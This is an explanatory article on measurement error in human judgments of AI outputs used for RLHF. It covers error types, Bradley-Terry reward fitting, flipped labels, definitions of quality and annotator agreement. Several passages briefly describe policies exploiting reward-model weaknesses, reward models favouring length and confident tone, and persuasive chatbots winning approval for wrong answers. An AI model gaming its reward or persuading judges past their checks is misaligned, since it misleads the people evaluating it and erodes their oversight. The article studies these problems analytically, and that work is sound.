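# Measurement error models for humans who judge AI outputs they cannot fully verify

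## Human judgments as measurements: the statistical background

Measurement error models are statistical models for data in which the recorded value of a quantity can differ from its true value. Epidemiologists use them for diets that people misremember and for blood pressure that varies between clinic visits. The same models apply to a newer kind of data, people's judgments of what AI systems write. Developers collect many of these judgments, as ratings, approvals or choices between two answers, and train AI systems on them, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

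A developer collects a judgment in order to learn about some property of an output, such as its correctness. Call that property the output's true quality, Q, and the recorded judgment J. The two come apart when the judge is tired, misreads the question, likes the tone of the answer or has no means of checking it. A simple model splits the discrepancy into two parts:

J = Q + bias + noise

Noise is random error that is unrelated to anything about the output, and it averages out over many independent judgments. Bias is systematic error that shifts judgments in the same direction whenever an output has a certain feature, so collecting more judgments does not reduce it.

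### From comparisons to a reward model

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, which is why much RLHF data consists of comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, in which models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred the second answer, which named a later president but was also longer and more careful in tone. We can't tell from the choice alone which of these differences led to the preference.

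A developer turns many such choices into a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal rewards each have an even chance of winning. If A's reward is higher by 1, A wins 73% of the time; if it is higher by 2, A wins 88% of the time. To fit the reward model, the developer searches for the rewards that make people's choices as probable as possible. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features that a language model computes from the text. The fit is then a logistic regression, in which the outcome is which answer won and the predictors are the differences between the two answers' features. Because the formula uses only differences in reward, adding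 10 to every answer's reward would fit the choices equally well.

The Bradley-Terry formula already assumes a model of judgment error. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows how to derive the formula by assuming that each answer has a fixed utility for the annotator, plus its own random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a kind of lopsided bell curve. The annotator picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. If the fixed part is true quality, the standard method amounts to J = Q + noise, with the bias term left out, so any systematic error the judges make ends up in the reward.

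The last step trains the policy, which is the AI system that produces the outputs. The training algorithm samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. Without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons. These methods still assume the Bradley-Terry formula, so errors in the labels also affect the policies they train.

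### Four kinds of error in a judgment

Statisticians classify measurement error by what it depends on. In the textbook case, classical error, a judgment J equals the true quality Q plus noise that averages zero and is independent of Q. A judge who scores the same proof 6 out of 10 on Monday and 7 on Thursday, for no reason connected with the proof, is making a classical error. Classical error makes judgments vary more than the true qualities do.

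Berkson error, which the statistician Joseph Berkson discussed in 1950, reverses the relation: Q = J + noise, with the noise independent of J. The true value varies around the recorded one. This error arises in epidemiology when researchers assign individuals a group-level value, as *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* describes. An evaluator introduces the same kind of error by giving every answer from a chatbot that chatbot's average rating. Individual answers are better or worse than the average, so the recorded values vary less than the true ones. Arslan (2026) points out in *Berkson Error* that predictions from a regression have this structure too. The same should hold for quality scores that a well-calibrated model predicts from an answer's text.

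Systematic error depends on a feature of the output, most simply its quality. Judges who avoid both ends of a ten-point scale score excellent answers too low and terrible answers too high. In the notation of *Measurement Error in Continuous Endpoints in Randomised Trials* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2018), the judgment is J = θ0 + θ1·Q + noise, where Q is quality, θ0 shifts all the judgments, and θ1 stretches or squeezes them. For these cautious judges, θ1 is below 1. A uniformly lenient judge produces a pure shift, which is fairly harmless because it cancels in any comparison between two answers, though it does matter for estimating how many answers are good enough to use.

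Error is differential when it depends on something other than Q that also matters to the analysis. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether chatbot A gives better answers than chatbot B, but chatbot A uses bullet points and the judges like them. The error is differential if, among answers of equal true quality, knowing which chatbot wrote an answer still helps to predict the judgment. This test follows from the definition in *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology* (Freedman, 2018).

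The judge can also be the cause. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during a session distort the labels systematically. Suppose raters become more lenient as they tire. If most of chatbot A's answers came up late in the session, the error would be differential, because it would favor chatbot A. With a random order, the leniency would only add noise to the comparison.

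Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that disagreement in preference data is mainly random error only if annotators share an understanding of what they are rating, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers. When the researchers removed annotators with highly inconsistent answers from two datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were only random error, the averages should have stayed roughly the same. Smaller panels would flip some verdicts by chance, and the inconsistent annotators may also have held different views from the rest. Still, the researchers found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, which noise with an average of zero would not do.

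### Noisy predictors and noisy outcomes

The harm that an error does depends on where the mismeasured quantity stands in the analysis. Suppose a company wants to know how much time better answers save its staff, and that in truth each extra point of quality saves 10 minutes. The company cannot observe Q, so it regresses minutes saved on the judgments J. The slope of a simple regression is the covariance of predictor and outcome divided by the variance of the predictor. Classical noise leaves the covariance alone, because it has nothing to do with the minutes saved, but it adds to the variance:

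fitted slope = true slope × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(noise))

The fraction on the right is the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in the judgments that comes from real differences in quality. If var(Q) and var(noise) are both 4, the ratio is 4/8, and the company estimates that a point of quality saves 5 minutes instead of the true 10. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. It remains even if the company collects more answers, because the estimate still converges on 5. Averaging four independent judgments of each answer reduces the noise variance to 1, which raises the ratio to 4/5 and the fitted slope to 8 minutes.

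Arslan shows the effect in a simulation with 3,000 observations per run, a true slope of 0.8 and a reliability of about two thirds. Over 1,000 runs, the average estimate was 0.538, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. With Berkson error in the predictor, the average estimate was 0.802, and 96.1% of the intervals contained the true value. Neither result necessarily holds in an analysis with several predictors. Classical error in more than one of them can bias a slope estimate in any direction, according to *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*.

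Statisticians developed errors-in-variables methods for problems in which the predictor is measured with noise. In reward modelling, the noisy human judgment is instead the outcome, and the predictors are features that a computer extracts from the text of the two answers being compared.

When J is regressed on some feature X of the answers, the slope is the covariance of X with Q + noise, divided by the variance of X. Noise that is independent of X contributes nothing to the covariance, and no noise enters the variance of X, so the slope is right on average. It is less precise, however. Nab and colleagues give the rule that a study needs its original sample size divided by the reliability, so a reliability of one half doubles the number of judgments required. The software package *mecor* (Nab, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) uses repeated measurements to correct random error in a predictor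 but has no such option for an outcome, where there is no bias to correct.

Systematic and differential error in an outcome are another matter. Nab and colleagues illustrate the difference with a trial of iron supplements in pregnancy, in which women who took iron had haemoglobin levels 6.9 grams per litre higher than women on placebo. The researchers simulated the trial 50,000 times with different faults in the blood test:

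| Simulated fault in the blood test | Average estimated effect (g/L) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9 |
| Random noise in both groups | about 6.9 |
| Readings 5% too high in both groups, plus noise | 7.2 |
| Readings 5% too high in the iron group only, plus noise in both | 13.3 |

The jump in the last row is large for a 5% fault because the inflation applies to the iron group's whole haemoglobin level, which is well over 100 grams per litre, and not just to the small difference between the groups. Five percent of that level is about 6 grams per litre, nearly as much as the real effect, and it would appear even if iron did nothing. Similarly, when two chatbots are close in quality, a slight preference for the style of one can outweigh the real difference.

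Berkson error is a further exception to the rule that noise in an outcome is harmless. Freedman shows that it reverses the usual pattern, shrinking the slope when it is in the outcome but leaving the slope unbiased when it is in the predictor. In a dietary study, researchers predicted women's potassium density from a questionnaire and compared the predictions by education. The predicted average was 66 milligrams per 1,000 kilocalories higher for postgraduates than for women with a high-school education, whereas an unbiased estimate of the gap was 220. An AI developer who compares systems on predicted ratings instead of human ratings risks understating the differences between them in the same way.

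### What happens when the outcome is a choice

The reassuring result for outcomes concerns additive noise and straight lines. Most reward models fit choices, and choices respond to noise differently.

If the Gumbel disturbances have scale τ, the chance that A beats B depends on (Q(A) − Q(B))/τ. When A is better by 2, judges choose it 88% of the time if τ = 1 but only 73% if τ = 2. A reward model fitted to the noisier judges gives A a lead of 1 instead of 2. The ranking stays the same but the gap halves, even though the noise is in the outcome and purely random. This would matter little if the noise were the same everywhere, because a developer could rescale all the rewards. However, Liu and colleagues note that the same annotator may be reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. Judges are likely to be noisier where answers are hard to check, so the fitted gaps are smaller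 there and training favours the better answer less strongly.

When labels flip at the same rate however far apart the answers are, large reward leads shrink proportionally more than small ones. If one label in ten flips, a true lead of 1 is estimated as about 0.8 and a true lead of 4 as about 2. A flexible reward model may also memorise the wrong labels, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes.

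Feature-dependent error can reverse the gaps in quality between answers, which is worse than shrinking them. Suppose judges favour long answers, as if every 100 extra words added 0.5 to the quality. Answer B is 0.8 worse than answer A but 200 words longer. Judges would choose B 31% of the time without the error, but the error gives B a net lead of 0.2, so they choose it 55% of the time. The reward model fits these choices by assigning a reward of Q plus 0.5 per 100 words. More comparisons make that estimate more precise, but comparisons alone cannot reveal the error, because they would look the same if long answers really were that much better. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists length, bullet points and a confident tone among the surface features that reward models learn to reward through such errors.

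Once the developer has fitted the reward model, training uses the reward r in place of quality Q to select answers. The reward is now a noisy predictor of quality, so attenuation applies again. If the reward were Q plus classical noise, with a reliability of one half, answers that scored 2 points above average would be only 1 point better on average. The other point would be error, and the harder training selects for high scores, the more such error the selected answers contain.

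### Approve or reject

Many judgments are yes or no, such as when a user presses a thumbs-up button or a reviewer accepts a piece of code. If true quality is also binary, so that each output is either correct or incorrect, two numbers describe how judges err. Sensitivity, s, is the share of correct outputs that they approve. The false positive rate, f, is the share of incorrect outputs that they approve. The discrimination gap, s − f, is how much more often they approve correct outputs than incorrect ones. Perfect judges have a gap of 1. If the gap is 0, approval carries no information about correctness, however many approvals a developer collects.

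The share of outputs that judges approve follows directly:

approval rate = f + (s − f) × share correct

If s is 0.9 and f is 0.4, the gap is 0.5. A chatbot that is correct 60% of the time then gets a 70% approval rate, and one that is correct 80% of the time gets 80%. The real difference of 20 points shrinks to 10, even though the judges treat both chatbots alike.

This is consistent with the rule that random noise in an outcome does no harm, because that rule is about classical error, and error in a yes-or-no judgment cannot be classical. A judge can only err downwards on a correct output and upwards on an incorrect one, so the error always depends on Q. In the notation of Nab and colleagues, it is systematic error with θ0 = f and θ1 = s − f.

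The same factor appears when a policy trains on yes-or-no rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) analyses a training algorithm under rewards with separate false positive and false negative rates. The average noisy reward is a biased version of the true one, and the useful signal is multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Since the false negative rate is 1 − s, that factor is again s − f. The policy still improves under this noise, but less efficiently.

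All of this assumes that s and f are the same for every system. Suppose the chatbot with 60% correct answers writes so persuasively that judges approve 70% of its incorrect answers, while s stays at 0.9. Its approval rate rises to 82%, higher than that of the chatbot with 80% correct answers. Dividing both approval rates by a common gap between s and f does not correct the ranking, because the gap is now 0.2 for the first chatbot and 0.5 for the second.

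## What "true quality" means when people judge AI outputs

Whether a judgment is wrong depends on how true quality is defined. The same approval can be correct under one definition and an error under another, so a judge's sensitivity and false positive rate change with the definition.

Suppose an AI system submits 100 changes to a software project, and 60 of them pass the project's automated tests. The maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, would accept 30 of those 60 and reject the rest of the 100. A judge approves exactly the 60 changes that pass. If true quality means passing the tests, the judge makes no errors, so s is 1 and f is 0. If it means acceptance by the maintainers, s is still 1, but f rises to 0.43 because the judge has approved 30 of the 70 changes they would reject. The discrimination gap therefore drops from 1 to 0.57.

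These proportions are close to real ones. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share may be different now.

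### Three definitions of quality

The simplest target is a checkable fact, such as whether a program passes its full set of tests. A judge makes a mistake by approving a program that fails or rejecting one that passes. This target leaves out whatever the tests don't examine. Some of the maintainers' rejections in METR's study concerned style and project conventions, which the tests did not measure. Others concerned changes that failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, which the tests had missed. Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, some of them because the tests are too strict.

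Another possible target is the verdict of an expert who has as much time as the task needs. A mistake is then any judgment that such an expert would overturn. This standard covers qualities that no test can score, such as the readability of code or the tact of a medical answer. It misses errors that experts share and what users know about their own needs. The developer must also decide which expert to ask. In a METR study, maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They worked without the usual automated checks, and many rejections were probably over details, since they rated about 85% of such changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. Even so, one maintainer's verdict is a noisy measurement of what maintainers in general would accept.

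A developer could instead aim for what the judge would prefer on reflection, after reading carefully and checking the facts. By this standard, a mistake is a choice the judge would take back, and two judges can want different things without either being wrong. But the standard doesn't account for anyone other than the judge. A shop owner who still prefers the product description with a false claim after full reflection has made no mistake.

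The reflective target may also have no definite value. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people form their preferences in new situations by reflecting, and uses conversations with a language model to help them reflect. If so, a different conversation might have led to a different preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several layers, which change over time, and that it is unclear which layer should count. For example, a student may want the answer to a homework problem tonight but also want to understand the subject by summer, and an AI tutor's reply can satisfy one wish while frustrating the other.

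For reasons like these, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their roles, such as that of a good assistant, instead of with preferences. The people affected would negotiate these standards. A mistake would then be a judgment that misapplies the agreed standard. This gives judges a clearer question, but the people negotiating the standard still have to settle their differences over values.

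### What disagreement can mean

Two judges who prefer different answers can both be right if each judge has a separate Q, but not if every output has a single true quality. The choices may look identical in the two cases. When 60% of judgments favour answer A, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a lead of about 0.4, whether all the judges are wavering or 60% of them firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B.

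Asking the same judges again would separate these cases, because only the judges who waver would change their answers. But it would not distinguish judges who hold different values from judges who interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Clearer instructions would remove this disagreement, but not one caused by different values.

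Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why annotators disagree in two datasets where several people judged each pair of answers: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000. Leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They sorted the causes into ten categories, and a single disagreement could have several causes.

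| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
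| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes, not annotator error. That follows if the target is each annotator's own preference. It may not follow under another target, because the categories describe how the answers differ, not whether anybody made a mistake. If the target is correctness, an annotator who picks a long wrong answer over a short right one has made an error, even if a taste for detail explains the choice. The last row also includes both error and taste, since some annotators overlook a false statement while others notice it and think it matters little. The classification itself involved judgment. When three of the researchers sorted the same examples, their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where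 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The finding still matters for training, because standard reward models treat the minority view as noise. One model that the researchers trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 scores rated its favoured answer an average of 1.57 points higher when annotators agreed and 1.22 points higher when they diverged. A policy trained on such rewards learns a preference that only some annotators hold almost as strongly as one they all share.

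### Experts who disagree

Ordinary annotators may disagree partly because they lack training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts judge AI responses about mental health, where a bad answer can be dangerous. Four language models wrote 360 responses to invented users, some of them suicidal or psychotic. After a 90-minute session to practise with the rubric, three certified psychiatrists each rated every response independently on eight five-point scales, including correctness, empathy and severity of potential harm.

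Agreement was poor on all eight. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which, like the reliability ratio, estimates the share of variance that comes from real differences between responses. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 and was 0.269 overall. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise the overall figure to 0.525, which is only fair by the usual guidelines. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about those that risked punishing ADHD behaviour.

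The psychiatrists agreed least on "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response states the limits of an AI. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was −0.203. A difference in strictness can make alpha negative even if raters don't rank the responses in opposite orders. For example, if three raters each gave the same score to every response, but each rater's score was different from the others', alpha would be about −0.5. One psychiatrist, Expert C, came close to giving every response the same score, with a 2 for 332 of the 360. Expert A gave mostly higher scores, averaging 3.8 compared with C's 2.1.

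Random error doesn't produce a gap this consistent. In interviews afterwards, C said that to score highly, a response had to remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A required only that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. More generally, A looked first for direct harm, Expert B asked whether the user would go on to seek help, and C emphasised cultural context. B also said that there is no objective test for a good response. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled, and that further discussion could not resolve it unless someone gave up a defensible clinical philosophy.

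The evidence against pure noise is strong, but it doesn't show that all the disagreement was about values. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't measure how much of the variation was random. The dispute over boundaries was partly about what the scale required. A rubric that specified whether an explicit disclaimer was required would have brought the scores closer, although the rubric's author would have had to side with A or C. B's concern was partly a prediction that a safe but cold response makes people close the chat and not try again. Data on what users did next could show whether that is true.

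Research proposals raise a similar problem, since nobody knows in advance which project will succeed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, little better than chance. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement afterwards was 49% across all confidence levels. Among judgments made with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%.

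For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that human experts agree with these labels 77% of the time, based on scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the comparison combined scores from two people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures cover only pairs in which one expert saw a clear difference. They measure agreement with experts, so they would stay high even if the experts shared a mistaken belief about which research works.

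Recordings of the discussions show why the experts differed. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- In 26%, a researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know of relevant earlier work. These are errors under any of the three targets.
- In 11%, the text was confusing or it was unclear how well the proposal answered its prompt.
- In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently.
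- In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise.

The remaining 19% had other causes. Differences in expectations are hard to classify because at least one researcher may be wrong, but nobody can yet tell which. Both judgments may be valid if the target is the expert's verdict, but if the target is how the research turns out, one may be an error that only the experiment will reveal.

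### Is it paternalistic to correct people's judgments?

A developer who corrects a person's judgment replaces that person's choice with one the developer thinks is better. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of the user's longer-term flourishing, and who should decide. It argues that technical work alone can't answer these questions.

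*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a correction. Its method puts less weight on choices that a language model rates as likely to reflect a cognitive bias. The researchers assume that people have true preferences which bias can hide, and they try to recover what a person would have chosen without that bias. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that even favouring simpler explanations can't rule out absurd accounts of people's choices, including one in which people are trying to frustrate their own preferences, so someone has to decide what counts as a mistake.

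The objection is more serious for some targets than for others. Someone who approves a broken program isn't asking for broken programs, so correcting the label overrides no preference. Replacing a person's judgment with an expert's is easy to defend when the person would defer to the expert, as most patients would about drug interactions, and harder to defend otherwise. The reflective target leaves the final decision to the judge in principle, but the developer usually has to guess what the judge would have concluded after reflection.

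Developers can check some of these guesses by showing judges the relevant facts and letting them revise, much as the researchers in TASTE did. This introduces a new risk if an AI system guides the judges' reflection. *Constructive Alignment* warns that satisfying people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects their agency or shapes what they want.

Horter and colleagues use a factual question called the Linda problem. Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement? Most people choose the second, which can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Logic and a statistician would give the same correction, and most people would probably accept it once they saw why, so the paternalism objection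 has little force here. One exception is a judge who took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, and who therefore answered a different question and needs clearer wording. Horter and colleagues tested their method on pairs with one designated unbiased answer, so their results don't show how it would treat a matter of taste.

One request in Zhang and colleagues' data raises a question of taste. It asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". A factual check can catch a recipe that leaves out the beans, but it can't choose between two good poems. A literary scholar could choose, but training on the scholar's choice would give users poems they like less, so the objection succeeds here. On the reflective target, a correction is justified only if the user would take the choice back, perhaps after noticing that the recipe doesn't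 work. The same adjustment can therefore be right for one question and wrong for the other. Lowering the reward for every long answer may remove an irrelevant influence from the Linda judgments, but it may also penalize a poem for the extra verse that the user liked.

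## Random error: inconsistent judgments and flipped labels

The simplest random error in a comparison is a flipped label. The judge thinks A is better but the dataset records a win for B, perhaps because the judge misread a line or clicked the wrong button. Suppose that a share r of all labels flips like this, whatever the answers are like, and that A would win with probability p if no labels flipped. A recorded win for A then means either that A won and the label stayed put, which has probability (1 − r)p, or that B won and the label flipped, which has probability r(1 − p). Adding the two gives

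observed probability = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = r + (1 − 2r)p

This is the approval-rate formula again, with s = 1 − r and f = r, so the discrimination gap is 1 − 2r.

If the true reward gap is 2 in A's favor, p is 0.88. With one label in five flipped, the observed probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.73. A reward model that treats these labels as correct infers a gap of about 0.99, roughly half the true gap, but still ranks A higher. The ranking stays correct for any flip rate r below one half, because r + (1 − 2r)p is above one half exactly when p is. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the ranking reverses.

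With flips, A's recorded share of wins can't exceed 1 − r, which here is 80%, however much better A is, so no fitted gap can exceed 1.39. Developers also need about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many comparisons to find out which of two nearly equal answers is better. Noisy labels are still worth keeping. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project, found that low-confidence labels improved its reward models less than confident ones did, but that leaving out the low-confidence labels made the models worse.

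Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a fixed error rate into their reward model. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and robot simulations, usually choosing within five seconds. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that a person answered at random. Half of random answers are wrong, so the error rate r was 0.05. On its own, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that errors become very rare as the gap in reward between two clips grows. At a gap of 10, people would choose the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. People misclick far more often than that, so without the adjustment a single misclick could distort the fitted rewards.

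Researchers can't determine r from choices on a single pair. If A wins 73% of the time, the true gap may be 1 with no flips, or 2 with a fifth of the labels flipped. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same difficulty for a judge's precision, the inverse of the noise scale τ, which researchers can estimate only if they already know the rewards of some options. Pairs in which nobody could honestly prefer the worse option would help, since any label favoring that option must be a flip. But researchers can learn little about hard pairs from a flip rate measured on easy ones unless the rate is the same everywhere.

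### When some comparisons flip more often than others

The error rate probably varies between comparisons. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed rate is unrealistic because the chance of an error depends on what the annotator is reading. They keep the formula above but give each comparison its own r, which they predict from the lengths of the two answers, how improbable the text is under a language model, and the gap in reward between the answers.

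When flip rates differ between comparisons, the fitted ranking can be wrong even if every rate is below one half. Suppose program A is better than program C by 2, but only because it handles a rare case that judges tend to overlook, so 40% of the labels flip. Program B is better than C by 1 for an obvious reason, so only 5% flip. A then wins 58% of its recorded comparisons with C, an apparent gap of 0.31, and B wins 71%, an apparent gap of 0.89. A reward model fitted to these comparisons ranks B above A, although A is better by 1.

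Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) worked out the general theory for yes-or-no labels in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. If every flip rate is below one half, the more common label for each case is still the right one, so A still beats C and B still beats C. But the order of the cases by probability can change. It stays the same if flips affect both labels equally, are most frequent where the true probability is near one half, and become rarer as the case becomes clearer. The researchers consider this a reasonable model of human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder cases.

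Even this pattern causes trouble for reward models, because they add up the gaps between answers. If seven answers are ranked and each is 0.5 better than the next, the best is 3 better than the worst. But if 40% of labels flip on such close pairs, each gap appears to be only about 0.1, and the total appears to be 0.6. Comparing the best and worst directly, with 5% of labels flipped, would show a gap of 2.3. No single set of rewards fits both figures, so the fitted reward depends on which pairs the developer collected. An answer compared only with near equals can end up below a worse answer that judges compared with a terrible one.

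### Asking the same person twice

The most direct way to measure random error is to ask people the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own queries, where one answer drew on stored memories about them. Three days later, ten participants rejudged 75 of the pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

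If each person has a usual preference and departs from it independently with probability r on each occasion, the two judgments match with probability (1 − r)² + r². Agreement of 68% then implies an r of 0.2, the rate in the worked example. The clear preferences imply about 0.15 and the slight ones about 0.29. This fits the idea that close pairs flip more often, but with only 46 clear and 29 slight preferences, the difference could be chance. A person who switched to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, so some mismatches weren't reversals.

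Ratings are also inconsistent. In an extreme case, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator in PRISM who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, 16.7% of an annotator's paired ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points out of 100. The most inconsistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings. Random answering may explain part of this, because it produces a systematic error when the correct rating is near the end of the scale. Someone who clicks at random on a 100-point scale averages 50, which is too low for a prompt that deserves 90.

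### Agreement between judges

Few datasets contain repeats, so developers usually report how often two people agree. For a choice between two answers, random clicking would give 50%.

The comparisons come from very different tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the comparisons used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) introduced HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic that many later studies reuse. Annotators for *Safe RLHF* (2023) judged helpfulness and safety separately, and in another round gave one overall preference. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement on 300 samples from a dataset labelled by language models. Professionals for *GDPval* (2025) compared work from their own occupations and spent over an hour on each comparison.

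| Source | Year | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Labelers with each other | 72% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 2022 | Labelers who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 2022 | Other labelers | 77.3% |
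| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2022 | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | 2023 | Crowdworkers, overall preference | 61.65% |
| *Safe RLHF* | 2023 | Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.00% |
| *Safe RLHF* | 2023 | Crowdworkers, safety only | 66.53% |
| *TaP* | 2025 | Human annotators | nearly 80% |
| *GDPval* | 2025 | Occupational experts | 71% |

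The differences between rows reflect the tasks as much as the people. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy and about 80% of the time when a person wrote one of them. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other.

Agreement rates also depend on whether judges can declare a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where judges of research ideas had that option, two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time but contradicted each other only 10% of the time. Other measures of agreement don't translate into percentages. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.890 on its human comparisons, weighted to penalize large disagreements more than small ones.

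The summarization project also offers a rough test of whether the disagreement behaves like random error. If every judge errs independently at the same rate, 72% agreement implies an r of about 0.17, and taking the majority of three labels should raise agreement with a researcher from 72% to about 78%. The reported rise was from 72% to 77%, so the disagreement averaged out nearly as much as independent random error would. But personal tastes that vary independently from judge to judge would average out in the same way, and this test can't detect an error that all the judges share.

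For that reason, agreement between judges doesn't measure their accuracy. Suppose each pair has one better answer and two judges agree on 68% of pairs. Exactly one judge is right whenever they disagree, but they could be both right or both wrong when they agree, so their average accuracy could be anything from 16% to 84%. It is 80% if they make errors independently and at the same rate, and do better than chance. Two judges who always choose the longer answer agree every time, but are right only as often as the longer answer is better. High agreement therefore doesn't show that judges are right, although low agreement does show that some of them are making errors if there is one true answer.

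AI judges often agree with each other more than people do. The two in *Distill, Debate, Discover* gave the same verdict 82% of the time, which could reflect better judgment or similar training. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, compared crowdworkers with OpenAI's model o3. The model's scores matched the average human score better than individual workers matched the average of their peers (alpha of 0.583 against 0.320). Where o3 and the workers disagreed, the researchers tended to side with o3 and suggested that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. If they are right, agreement with the workers understates o3's accuracy.

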